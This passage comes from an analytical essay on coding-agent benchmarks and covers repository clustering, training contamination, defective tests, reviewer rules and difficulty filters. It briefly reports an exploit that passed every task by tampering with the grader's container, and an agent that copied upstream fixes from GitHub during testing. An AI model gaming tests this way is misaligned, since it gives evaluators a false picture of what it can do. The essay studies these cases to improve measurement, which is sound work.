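Here m is the number of tasks per repository and ρ is the correlation between an agent's results on two tasks from the same repository. (The earlier formulas used ρ for the retention rate.) Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective size, the number of independent tasks that would give an equally precise score.

If 500 tasks are spread equally over 12 repositories and ρ is 0.05, each repository has 41.7 tasks, so the design effect is 1 + 40.7 × 0.05 = 3.03 and the effective size is about 165. For an agent that scores 70%, the 95% margin of error grows from 4 points to 7. At that score, a ρ of 0.05 means that the agent's results on individual repositories typically differ from its average by about 10 points. Adding more tasks from the same 12 repositories would not help much, because the effective size can never exceed 12 / 0.05 = 240.

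Real benchmarks rarely divide their tasks equally. Kim and colleagues measure the spread with the effective number of repositories:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_k²)

where each p is one repository's share of the tasks. Twelve equal repositories give 12. The original SWE-bench also has twelve, but Django supplies 37% of its tasks and SymPy 17%, which brings the effective number down to 5.3 at most. For repositories of unequal size, m in the design effect becomes the number of tasks divided by the effective number of repositories. A set of 500 tasks with SWE-bench's proportions would therefore have an effective size of about 88 at best, again with ρ at 0.05.

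Filters can change this spread without anyone intending it. Kim and colleagues selected tasks whose descriptions contained every type of information they wanted to vary, then dropped a few that their pipeline had rewritten badly. The 381 selected tasks have an effective number of 13.9, compared with 11.0 for the 848 they excluded. Django makes up 22.5% of the excluded tasks, while no repository accounts for more than 12.3% of the selected ones.

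Kim and colleagues allow for clustering in their confidence intervals by resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks, 10,000 times. Many published intervals treat every task as independent. For example, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, gives the model Haiku 5.5 a score of 87.2%, with an interval from 84.4% to 89.6%. Its 642 tasks come from at most eleven repositories. If ρ were 0.05 and the repositories were equal in size, the interval should be about twice as wide.

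The correction is needed for claims about other repositories, but not for predicting an agent's results on further tasks from the same eleven. Comparing two agents on the same tasks usually requires a smaller correction, because difficulty that affects both agents equally cancels out.

Collecting tasks from many repositories is the direct remedy. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) selected 294 tasks from 169 repositories for its benchmark. If ρ is 0.05 and the tasks are spread evenly across the repositories, their effective size is about 284, compared with 165 for the hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks.

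### Tasks a model has already seen

A benchmark task is contaminated for a model if the model has trained on the task or its solution. The same task can therefore be a fair test of one model and a poor test of another.

Agents can also look up a fix during the test, which needs a different remedy. When Dan and colleagues ran a frontier model on SWE-Bench Pro, it copied the developers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Blocking the network and deleting later code history prevent this kind of copying, but they don't affect what the model has memorized.

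OpenAI grew suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require a parameter called `edit_only` that is not specified in the issue. The model's reasoning contained the parameter's name and the approximate Django version that introduced it.

OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorized details of each Verified task. GPT-5, which was given the task's number, description, reference patch and tests, had 15 turns to draw out those details. It could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, from none to strong. For the strong cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI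 published.

All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but some of the published examples are stronger evidence of memorization than others. Gemini received only a task number and produced the correct patch for a Django username check, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 produced the exact patch for another Django task, but its prompt included the hint that the code "shouldn't make a database query when username is None", which suggests most of the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a two-line comment and four lines of code from astropy word for word. The developers' fix deleted those lines, so an agent working on the task would find them in the repository anyway. This shows that the model had memorized astropy's old source code, but not necessarily the fix.

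OpenAI gives no count of contaminated tasks for any model, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. The post describes no comparison with tasks newer than the models, which would show how often a capable model can guess such details without having seen them. OpenAI chose the three models to exclude reasoning models and acknowledges that they probably differ in capability. A model may also reveal a patch after 15 turns of coaxing yet fail to recall it while solving the task, or may have seen a patch that it never reveals. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases of contamination, and no model produced a complete patch word for word. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because of faulty tests.

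In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimated how common such memories are. They gave each model a task number and a small part of the issue, without the code, and revealed more of the issue in each round. Human experts judged whether the answers contained task-specific information that was not in the prompt. Every model showed clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of Verified tasks and recalled part of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

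The 65% includes tasks where a model only named the right file or function, and a programmer who knows Django can often do that from the issue alone. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the correct file up to 76% of the time on benchmark tasks and up to 53% of the time on tasks from outside the benchmark. A filter that discarded every task with a correctly named file would remove about two thirds of Verified, including many tasks where the model had only guessed the file. Discarding only tasks with recalled patches or tests would remove closer to a fifth, but would keep tasks where the model remembers the idea of the fix but not its wording.

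Chen and colleagues also disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting parts of it without changing what it did. GPT-5.4-mini's score on Verified fell from 46.8% to 35.6%, and three other models' scores fell by between 6.0 and 14.4 points. Renaming lowered scores the most, and rewording the issue had little effect on its own.

Disguising code might make any task harder, so the team repeated the test on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.27% with and without the disguise. This is good evidence that it relied on memory on Verified, although the control is small. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on Verified, and losing the same proportion on the new tasks would have meant only about five tasks. The disguise also hides familiar names, which help anyone who knows a project well,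 so part of the drop on Verified may have come from the model being less able to use its knowledge of the projects, rather than from failing to recall answers.

Anthropic used a memorisation filter when it reported results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to published notes on the model's system card, a Claude-based auditor read each patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. The auditor looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If the auditor flagged a task for any model, Anthropic removed that task from every model's score. At a probability threshold of 0.7, this removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. Before filtering, the lead ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points, so if the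 auditor found most of the memorised patches, they explain only a small part of the lead.

A filter that discards tasks when the agent's patch resembles the reference patch will tend to remove tasks the agent passed, because correct patches resemble the reference more often than wrong ones do. This lowers the score even when the agent remembered nothing. Tasks whose fixes leave little room for variation are the most likely to be removed by mistake. The filter can also miss a remembered fix that the model writes differently. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little overlap between agents' patches and the originals on its own tasks, but acknowledges that this does not prove the tasks are uncontaminated.

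### Date cut-offs

A date cut-off keeps only tasks newer than the model, which removes the need to detect whether the model has memorized a task. Badertdinov and colleagues record when each issue and pull request appeared, and their leaderboard marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. The rule is cautious because training data ends some time before release. Each model also has a different set of clean tasks, so a fair comparison of several models has to use tasks newer than all of them.

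Their open-source models scored lower on fresh tasks than on Verified:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks from March and April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.7% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3-1226 | 35.2% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 9.3% |

Badertdinov and colleagues suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the Verified scores. But the two sets differ in much more than date. Human engineers screened Verified, while the fresh tasks went through automatic checks, which the team warns may leave in unclear or unsolvable tasks. Other filters, however, made the fresh set easier by limiting patches to three files and 500 words and excluding tasks that a language model rated as difficult.

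A cleaner comparison is with January 2025 tasks that passed the same filters. Only one of 13 models, GPT-4.1, did noticeably worse on the March and April tasks, falling from 31.1% to 26.7%. This suggests that a few months' difference in date has little effect by itself. But the comparison is a weak test for contamination, because the January tasks may also have been too recent for most of the models to have seen.

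Critics of date filters argue that they change the kind of task as well as its age. Chen and colleagues describe fresh benchmarks as limited in scale and in the types of issue they cover. Recent task sets also over-represent quick fixes. A team collecting tasks in May can include an issue from March only if developers resolved it within about two months, so the set misses bugs that take a year to fix. Jimenez and colleagues, however, reported for the original SWE-bench that "difficulty does not correlate with issue resolution date" (quoted in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, 2025). That finding dates from 2023, when models solved very few tasks, and concerns difficulty within twelve projects rather than the types of work.

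OpenAI argues that gains on Verified increasingly reflect how much of the benchmark a model saw in training. For comparing recent models, this contamination is a bigger problem than the change in task mix that comes with using fresh tasks, because it is much harder to correct. Anyone can count the repositories, bug fixes and large patches in a fresh set and reweight the results to match an older one, provided the fresh set has some tasks of each kind. Outsiders rarely know which tasks a model trained on, and even a complete list would not show how much the training helped. Older tasks are still useful for comparing two versions of the agent software around a single model, since the model's training is the same in both cases.

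## Filters for task quality

Quality filters are meant to remove tasks with faulty descriptions or tests, which make a task a bad measure even if it is unique and new to every model. SWE-bench Verified went through a large human review for this purpose, but a later audit still found defects in at least 16% of its tasks.

### Kinds of defect

A task defect makes a correct solution fail or an incorrect one pass. The first four rows of this table follow the categories in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro.

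| Defect | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests demand a detail that the description leaves open | Too low |
| Incomplete description | The tests check behaviour that the description never mentions | Too low |
| Lenient tests | The tests accept a fix that does only part of the job | Too high |
| Misleading description | The description points towards behaviour that the tests reject | Too low |
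| Broken environment | The tests fail or pass for reasons unrelated to the agent's patch | Either |

In one Verified task, a user asks for pylint's diagram tool to read Python type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the developer made up while writing the fix. An agent can make the tool read type hints correctly and still fail with an import error. Jimenez and colleagues searched the test logs for this problem when they built SWE-bench, but did not remove this task. Tests can also be too strict about the value a function returns. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, describe a Django date widget that crashed when someone submitted an enormous year. The test requires the repaired widget to return the string "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the widget returns what the user entered. An agent that extends this behaviour to enormous years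 fixes the crash but fails the test.

One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three issues. The task description mentions only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue and then failed the tests for the other two.

Overly strict tests are hard to distinguish from incomplete descriptions, since any unstated requirement could count as a fault in the test or in the description. A filter discards the task either way, so the distinction matters mainly to someone who wants to repair the task.

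Descriptions can also be misleading. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, mention an issue in which the user suggests using a `FutureWarning`, which the developers' own fix did not use. An agent that follows the suggestion is at a disadvantage.

Lenient tests sometimes come from a faulty reference patch. Tests written to confirm an incomplete fix will usually accept another fix with the same gap. *PAIChecker* (2026) compared all 500 Verified issues with their pull requests and found 68 mismatches. In 16 of these, the pull request solved the problem only partly and needed a follow-up, and in 14 it introduced new bugs.

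Environment defects depend on the computer as well as the task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that the research group could validate on its own infrastructure. The other 16 may run properly elsewhere. Writing new tasks by hand does not prevent the problem. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) records that Datacurve, the company behind the DeepSWE benchmark, had to correct some tasks after the software they depended on changed, and to remove tests that passed or failed unpredictably.

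*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any task. The exploit worked because the official graders ran their tests inside a container that the agent or its patch could modify, and then accepted the output.

### Faulty annotations on sound tasks

Some benchmarks attach extra information to each task, and that information can be wrong even when the task is fine. If a *ContextBench* annotator marks the wrong code as necessary for a fix, the error affects an agent's score for finding relevant code but not its resolve rate.

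To check the marks, the *ContextBench* team gave GPT-5 only the marked code from the repository and had it write five patches. If at least one passed the official tests, the team treated the marked code as sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything unnecessary. If all five failed, two more annotators marked the code from scratch and repeated the check. The three annotators then agreed on a final version, because the task might have been too hard for GPT-5.

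Five attempts are enough only if GPT-5 has a reasonable chance of solving the task. With complete context and a 30% chance per attempt, it would pass at least once 83% of the time, if the attempts are independent. With a 5% chance it would pass only 23% of the time, so five failures on a hard task are weak evidence that the marks are incomplete. The check also depends on sound tests, since an overly strict test can make complete marks look insufficient. Incomplete marks can look sufficient if the test is too lenient or if GPT-5 memorized the fix in training.

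The appendix presents the final filter as a filter for annotation quality. If failing the GPT-5 check counted against a task in that filter, the benchmark would favour tasks that GPT-5 can solve, and GPT-5 is one of the four models it compares. In the main text, however, annotators settle the difficult cases by agreement, which suggests a weaker effect.

The team also worried that the marks might depend on which correct fix the annotators started from. To check, it traced the necessary code from two different working patches for each of 82 tasks. The two sets of marks overlapped by 95% on average, measured as the code in both sets divided by the code in either.

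### How OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team and 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 tasks, a random sample of the original 2,294. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) shows why the review was needed with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a `copy` setting had no effect and asked whether they were missing something. An agent might reasonably make the setting work, but the test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words scikit-learn's developers chose after discussing the pull request.

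OpenAI's engineers labelled 50 tasks themselves and used them to test prospective reviewers. The reviewers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but had time to study them. Three people independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on two questions:

- Is the description too vague to be fair?
- Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?

A rating of 2 or 3 meant the task was unfit for use. Reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix, assuming the task was sound. They could report other serious problems in a free-text field. Lenient tests had no rating scale of their own, so reviewers looked harder for defects that lower scores than for those that raise them.

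OpenAI used the highest of the three ratings, so a single reviewer could discard a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. With other problems included, the review removed 68.3%. The first two figures add up to 31 points more than the total removed, so at least 31% of the tasks must have had both flags.

About 539 tasks passed the filters. OpenAI then kept as many of the tasks rated above an hour as possible and chose the rest at random to reach 500. This last step could change the set only slightly, because it removed only about 39 tasks. The final set has 45 tasks rated above an hour, or 9%. If those were all the long tasks that passed the filters, their share before the last step was 8.3%.

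GPT-4o's best score with open-source agent software rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The formula for the selection effect gives a rough estimate of its score x on the discarded tasks: 0.317 × 33.2% + 0.683 × x = 16%, so x is about 8%. If every discarded task had been impossible, the score would have risen to about 50%. GPT-4o could therefore pass some of the discarded tasks, either because they were sound or despite their defects.

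The filter could also have raised the score by leaving a larger share of quick fixes. OpenAI checked this by comparing scores within bands of estimated fix time. If the filter had only changed the mix of bands, the score within each band would have stayed the same. Instead, scores rose within bands, most clearly in the two shortest, which contain the most tasks.

This is good evidence that the filter did more than shift tasks between bands, but it does not show that the filter removed only impossible tasks. The bands are wide enough that a filter could remove fixes that take 50 minutes and keep fixes in the same band that take 20. A clear description also makes a task easier, even when an agent could have worked out what a vague one meant.

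### Combining reviewers' judgements

Letting any one of three reviewers discard a task catches more defects but also removes more sound tasks, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose each reviewer independently flags 20% of sound tasks by mistake and misses 40% of defective ones. A task survives only if no reviewer flags it, so the rule discards 49% of sound tasks (1 − 0.8³) and keeps 6.4% of defective ones (0.4³).

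The next table applies different rules to a pool in which 40% of the tasks are defective.

| Flags needed to discard | Sound tasks discarded | Defective tasks kept | Share of pool kept | Defective share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 49% | 6% | 33% | 8% |
| Two of three | 10% | 35% | 68% | 21% |
| All three | 1% | 78% | 91% | 35% |

The one-flag rule keeps only a third of this invented pool, even though most of its tasks are sound. OpenAI's review kept a similar share of SWE-bench, 31.7%, so the 68.3% it removed is a poor estimate of the share of tasks that were defective. Other combinations of error rates would give the same retention rate, so the example does not show the true share either.

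Reviewers seldom make independent mistakes. If judging a test requires knowing an unwritten Django convention, three people new to Django may all miss the same defect. Adding reviewers with the same background then helps less than the table shows, and more than 6% of defective tasks survive.

A second review can recover some of the sound tasks that the one-flag rule would lose. When OpenAI audited Verified in February 2026, at least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem that any of them reported. If six reviewers each wrongly flagged 20% of sound tasks, and their errors were independent, about 74% of sound tasks would get at least one flag. Without the second check, the one-flag rule would discard all of those tasks.

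### What OpenAI's audits found

The February audit covered 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. The engineers found serious defects in 82 of them (59.4%). Strict tests affected 35.5% of the 138, tests of unmentioned functionality affected 18.8%, and other problems affected 5.1%.

Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. The share of defective tasks could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 362 that o3 solved consistently. Impossibly strict tests should be rare among those, since o3 kept passing them, but lenient tests could be common, because the audit left out any task that o3 consistently passed with incomplete fixes. The 59.4% defect rate should not be applied to the whole benchmark, since defects are more common among tasks that agents fail.

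Two other findings suggest that lenient tests were a problem. Zhang and colleagues cite work that found, a year after Verified's release, 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong patches. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stronger tests for the benchmark. These tests rejected about 20% of the previously passing patches from the top 30 submissions. Some of the new tests may be too strict, so the 20% may include correct patches.

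For the July audit, OpenAI started with all 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. An automated filter read the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews then examined only those 286:

- In the agent-assisted review, AI agents inspected each repository, ran tests and studied failed attempts. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
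- In the human review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, tests and reference patch before consulting the automated analysis, and judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%. They differ partly because the engineers picked lenient tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Access to the repository may also have contributed to the difference, because an agent could find a convention there that settled a seemingly missing requirement.

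"Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks. Either the automated filter raised almost no false alarms or the engineers expected to find defects in tasks they knew were suspect. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped tell these explanations apart.

Such a sample would also have shown how many defects the filter missed. The other 445 tasks got no detailed review. If 10% of them are broken, the engineers' total rises from 249 to about 293, or 40% of the benchmark. The July audit therefore gives good evidence about the flagged tasks but much less about the overall defect rate. OpenAI considered the results serious enough to withdraw its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

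### Estimates from outside OpenAI

Aggarwal and Hu had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, rate every task on whether every reasonable correct fix would pass its tests. The models were given each task's description and tests, but not the repository or reference patch. A task counted as too strict only if both models rated it that way. On 206 test cases with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

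It flagged 117 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro (35%). It flagged 85% of the Verified tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. This supports OpenAI's decision to search for strict tests among the tasks that o3 failed.

The accuracy figures come from fairly clear cases. The sound examples were tasks that reviewers had approved and nearly every leading agent had solved. They all came from Verified, so the rate of false flags on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown.

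Aggarwal and Hu checked the flags by running code, using 2,186 failed patches for 108 of the flagged Verified tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 loosened the tests wherever it also classified them as requiring unstated details. The new tests still had to fail on the old code and pass on the reference patch and the patches that had already succeeded. They passed on 61% of the failed patches.

Weaker tests let more patches pass even if nothing was wrong with the original tests. As a control, the same model loosened the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the patches that had failed the original tests then passed. Most of these patches came from only five tasks. For four of those five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

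If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks counted as correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 solved tasks, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as upper limits because some patches may be wrong. Even half these gains would be large on a leaderboard where entries are a few tasks apart.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) applied a higher standard of proof to 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection for training agents. It counted a test as too strict only if a model wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and the test rejected it. This rules out hypothetical complaints, but a language model still has to judge whether the alternative is reasonable.

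Before OpenAI's audits, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, estimated Verified's error rate at 5% to 10%. They identified 85 tasks that none of the top five submissions had solved, checked 40 by hand, and judged 14 of those (35%) invalid. Applying that rate to about 80 unsolved tasks gives 6% of the benchmark. Extending it to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved gives 10%.

They applied a fairly strict standard, counting one task as invalid because its issue mentions negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes. The small sample explains part of the gap with OpenAI, since 14 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate from about 22% to 50%. OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each task, and they would notice more hidden requirements. OpenAI's estimate of at least 16% is therefore better supported, although the two groups looked at different selections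 of difficult tasks.

Datacurve compared SWE-Bench Pro with its own DeepSWE. It drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and asked a language model whether each patch really solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the error rates:

| Error by the benchmark's tests | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
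|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Rejected a correct solution | 24% | 1.1% |

The main strength of this comparison is that the tasks were selected randomly, so they include ones that look unproblematic. But all the patches for one task are run against the same tests, so the 900 runs per benchmark are much less informative than 900 separate tasks would be. The 24% could come from seven or eight badly tested tasks. It is also a share of patches, while OpenAI's 30% is a share of tasks, so the similar numbers are only loose confirmation.

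Datacurve has an obvious interest in the result and uses the audit on its website to introduce DeepSWE, rounding the SWE-Bench Pro figures to 8% and 25%. The 0.3% may well be accurate for the patches Datacurve collected, but it covers only 30 tasks and relies on a language model's judgement, so it does not show that DeepSWE's tests would catch most incomplete fixes.

### Why scores can exceed the share of sound tasks

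By July 2026, the best published score on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks was 80.3%, or 587 of 731, according to OpenAI. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482, or 65.9%, were sound. The best model must then have passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If the agent-assisted count of 200 was right instead, it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks.

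Lenient tests make a task easier, so they could account for many of these passes. The engineers flagged lenient tests in 9.4% of tasks (about 69), and the agent-assisted review flagged them in 4.1% (about 30). Even if the model passed all of these tasks, at least 36 passes on broken tasks would still need another explanation by the engineers' count, or at least 26 by the review's.

Some unstated requirements are easy to guess because models and developers have learned many of the same habits. An agent may choose the expected name or error message without being told. Aggarwal and Hu give examples from the four supposedly sound tasks that their judges flagged. The tests required choices that the descriptions left open, such as a particular list order, and nearly all the leading submissions made those choices anyway. Across all the flagged Verified tasks, however, the top 30 submissions resolved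 an average of 31%, compared with 88% of the others.

A model can also supply a missing detail from memory, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. And reviewers may have mislabeled some passable tasks as broken.

An agent can therefore score above the share of sound tasks. But as agents' scores approach that share, more of the difference between them comes from defective tasks, where a better guess or a remembered detail can count as much as better programming.

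### Why strict filters favour small changes

SWE-bench Multilingual contains 300 tasks in nine programming languages. Its builder excluded issues that lacked detail, pull requests that covered several issues or departed from the proposed approach, and tests that would reject valid solutions. According to the release note on the SWE-bench site, looking for well-defined problems and unambiguous tests "naturally selects" pull requests that change only a few lines. The median reference patch changes 10 lines, and 95% of patches change at most 110.

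A filter that discards a task for one unstated detail will remove large changes more often than small ones, even if developers describe every detail equally carefully. Suppose each detail that the tests check has an independent 5% chance of being missing from the description. A small fix with five tested details then has a 77% chance of passing the filter (0.95⁵), while a larger change with 30 has a 21% chance (0.95³⁰).

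SWE-bench Verified shows the same pattern. Reviewers estimated that 77.8% of the 1,699 original tasks in the sample would take less than an hour, which leaves about 377 longer tasks. OpenAI included as many of the longer tasks that passed the filter as it could, and Verified has 45, so about 12% of the longer tasks passed. Of the roughly 1,322 shorter tasks, about 494 passed, or 37%. Shorter tasks were three times as likely to pass, the same ratio as in the invented quality filter that increased Agent A's lead.

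Brand and Denain point out that the review also removed issues an engineer could have solved with more context, and that real requests are often vague. So a score on the remaining tasks does not show whether an agent can work out what someone wants.

The argument for strict filtering is that a defective large task doesn't help measure work on large changes. If the test requires a function name that nobody could guess, the result mostly measures luck or memory. SWE-Bench Pro illustrates the risk of including more large changes. Deng and colleagues left out tiny edits and had engineers add missing requirements, yet Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks and 23% of SWE-bench Verified's, using the same method for both.

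Strict filtering is a sound choice for a benchmark of small, clearly described fixes, provided people read its scores as results on such fixes. Applying the one-flag rule equally to tasks of every length is harder to defend. OpenAI had about 1,322 short tasks for roughly 455 places, so it could lose many good ones and still fill those places. It had only 377 long tasks and lost about 332 of them. Reviewing those 332 again would have added about a fifth to the original reviewing work, and any sound tasks recovered would have been long ones, which Verified has the fewest of.

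## Filters for solvability and difficulty

The strict review behind SWE-bench Verified removed most of the long tasks, although nobody intended to select by difficulty. Other filters select by difficulty explicitly. Benchmark builders often say they filter for "solvable" tasks, but they use the word for three different checks.

| What the builders check | What the check removes | Usual effect on scores |
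|---|---|---|
| The reference patch passes the tests | Tasks whose code won't install or whose tests don't work | Up |
| An agent or a person can solve the task from what is given | Tasks that are impossible as stated | Up |
| Not too many agents solve the task already | Easy tasks | Down |

Badertdinov and colleagues run the reference patch to confirm "task solvability". *ContextBench* uses "agent solvability" for the number of agents that have solved a task, and favours tasks where that number is low. A reader told only that a team filtered for solvability therefore can't tell whether the filter raised or lowered scores.

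### What a working reference patch proves

Badertdinov and colleagues install each project in a container and keep a task only if it has at least one fail-to-pass test and the reference patch leaves none of the pull request's tests failing. Of about 153,400 candidates, 21,336 (14%) passed.

Many of the lost tasks were probably sound. The team says installation was the bottleneck, since a language model had to work out how to install each project from its files. When the team tried this method on 18 SWE-bench tasks that people had set up by hand, it worked for eight with three attempts per task and for nine with ten attempts. Some of the failures came from software that couldn't read the output of unusual test tools, such as Django's. The sample is small, but it suggests that this check favours projects with simple installation and standard test tools, regardless of how hard their bugs are.

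A task that passes the check has at least one patch that satisfies its tests. Its description may still omit details the tests require, because the developer wrote the patch and the tests together. For example, the pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation` passes. Searching the test logs for missing names should catch such tasks, but according to Badertdinov and colleagues, SWE-bench ran some projects' tests with error details switched off, which can hide those names, so they switched them on. In their full collection, they only record missing-name errors, because a task about a genuinely broken import produces the same message. They discard every task with such an error from their smaller benchmark, so it may have lost some real bugs.

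### Whether anyone can solve the task

The reviewers of SWE-bench Verified read each task to judge whether someone could solve it. Other benchmark builders check this by running an agent on the tasks. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), a study of why agents fail, used 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling, and left out any that an agent could not at least partly solve.

A pass is fairly good evidence that a task is possible, although the agent may have remembered the fix or passed a lenient test. Failures are harder to interpret. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) found that 55 of the 500 Verified tasks had not been solved by any agent in its data, while 29 had been solved by every agent. Twelve of the 55 need a change of at most ten lines in a single file, and Verified's annotators had rated them as easy. The best agent found the right file in all twelve and edited it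 in ten. In one case, the agent tried to stop a value from changing, whereas the developers let it change and made sure the new value was never saved.

A filter that drops never-solved tasks would remove these twelve along with the impossible ones. Some of the twelve may be impossible too, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged most of the Verified tasks that no leading submission had solved. Only a check of each task's tests and description can determine which of the twelve are solvable.

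The same filter also misses many defects. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* found 142 tasks with overly strict tests in one set of training tasks. Dropping the tasks the model never solved would have removed 57 of these, or 40%. The model solved the other 85 at least once, perhaps by guessing the detail the description left out.

### Rules that pull in opposite directions

Difficulty filters can favour easy tasks or hard ones. Badertdinov and colleagues chose the 294 tasks in their 2025 benchmark to be of "manageable complexity for current models". They required each task to have a reference patch of at most three files and 500 words, no more than 50 fail-to-pass tests, and a difficulty rating below 3 from a language model.

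The limit on files probably mattered more than the difficulty rating. In the full collection of 21,336 tasks, at least a quarter of the reference patches change four or more files, while at most 5% of tasks have a difficulty rating of 3. The proportions may differ among the 2025 tasks. The same team warns that counting files can mislead, since a change to many files may only repeat one simple edit. Its difficulty ratings are not very precise either. The model that produced them was right 81% of the time about whether a task would take more than an hour, while answering "no" every time would have been right 76% of the time.

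*ContextBench* instead favored large, scattered edits, so it was more likely to include a change to four files, which the 294-task benchmark excluded.

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead filtered problems using one model's results. Its 3,920 self-contained programming problems, in 20 languages, test code writing rather than agents' work in a repository. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a moderately capable model, tried each candidate problem ten times, and the team discarded any problem the model solved every time. This removed 25.1% of the Python problems.

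| Benchmark | Main difficulty rule | Tasks it favours |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, 2025 subset | At most 3 files and 500 words of patch, with a low difficulty rating | Small, easier changes |
| ContextBench | Few leaderboard agents solved it; large, scattered edits | Large, harder changes |
| AutoCodeBench | One model did not solve it ten times out of ten | Harder problems |
| AutoCodeBench-Lite | At least two passes among all tested models, then the least-solved first | Hard problems that some model can solve |

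Chou and colleagues also ran a quality check, in which DeepSeek-R1 looked for mismatches between each problem and its tests. They tracked five models through both filters, using 3,600 sampled problems in six languages:

| Model | Before filtering | After dropping easy problems | After the quality check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4% | 31.6% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 28.7% | 36.2% |
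| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1% | 25.7% | 31.6% |
| o3 | 46.4% | 28.1% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9% | 17.1% | 22.0% |

Dropping easy problems lowered scores by 18 to 23 points, and then dropping faulty ones raised scores by 5 to 8. DeepSeek-R1, which performed the quality check, gained the most from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved half of the original problems, so the last column alone could overstate how hard those problems were for the models.

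The smaller Lite version removes the hardest and easiest problems by excluding those with fewer than two passes across all the models tested, then keeping the least-solved of the rest. Claude Opus 4, the strongest model, rose from 52.4% on the full benchmark to 64.5% on Lite, largely because Lite leaves out the problems that no model solved, which make up about a quarter of the full benchmark. The weak Qwen3-1.7B, run in its reasoning mode, fell from 11.2% to 10.8%. The gap between them therefore grew from 41 points to 54, as Chou and colleagues intended.

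### Why hard tasks are more often defective

Overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions make agents fail. Selecting tasks that agents fail therefore also selects for these defects, and the effect gets stronger as agents improve.

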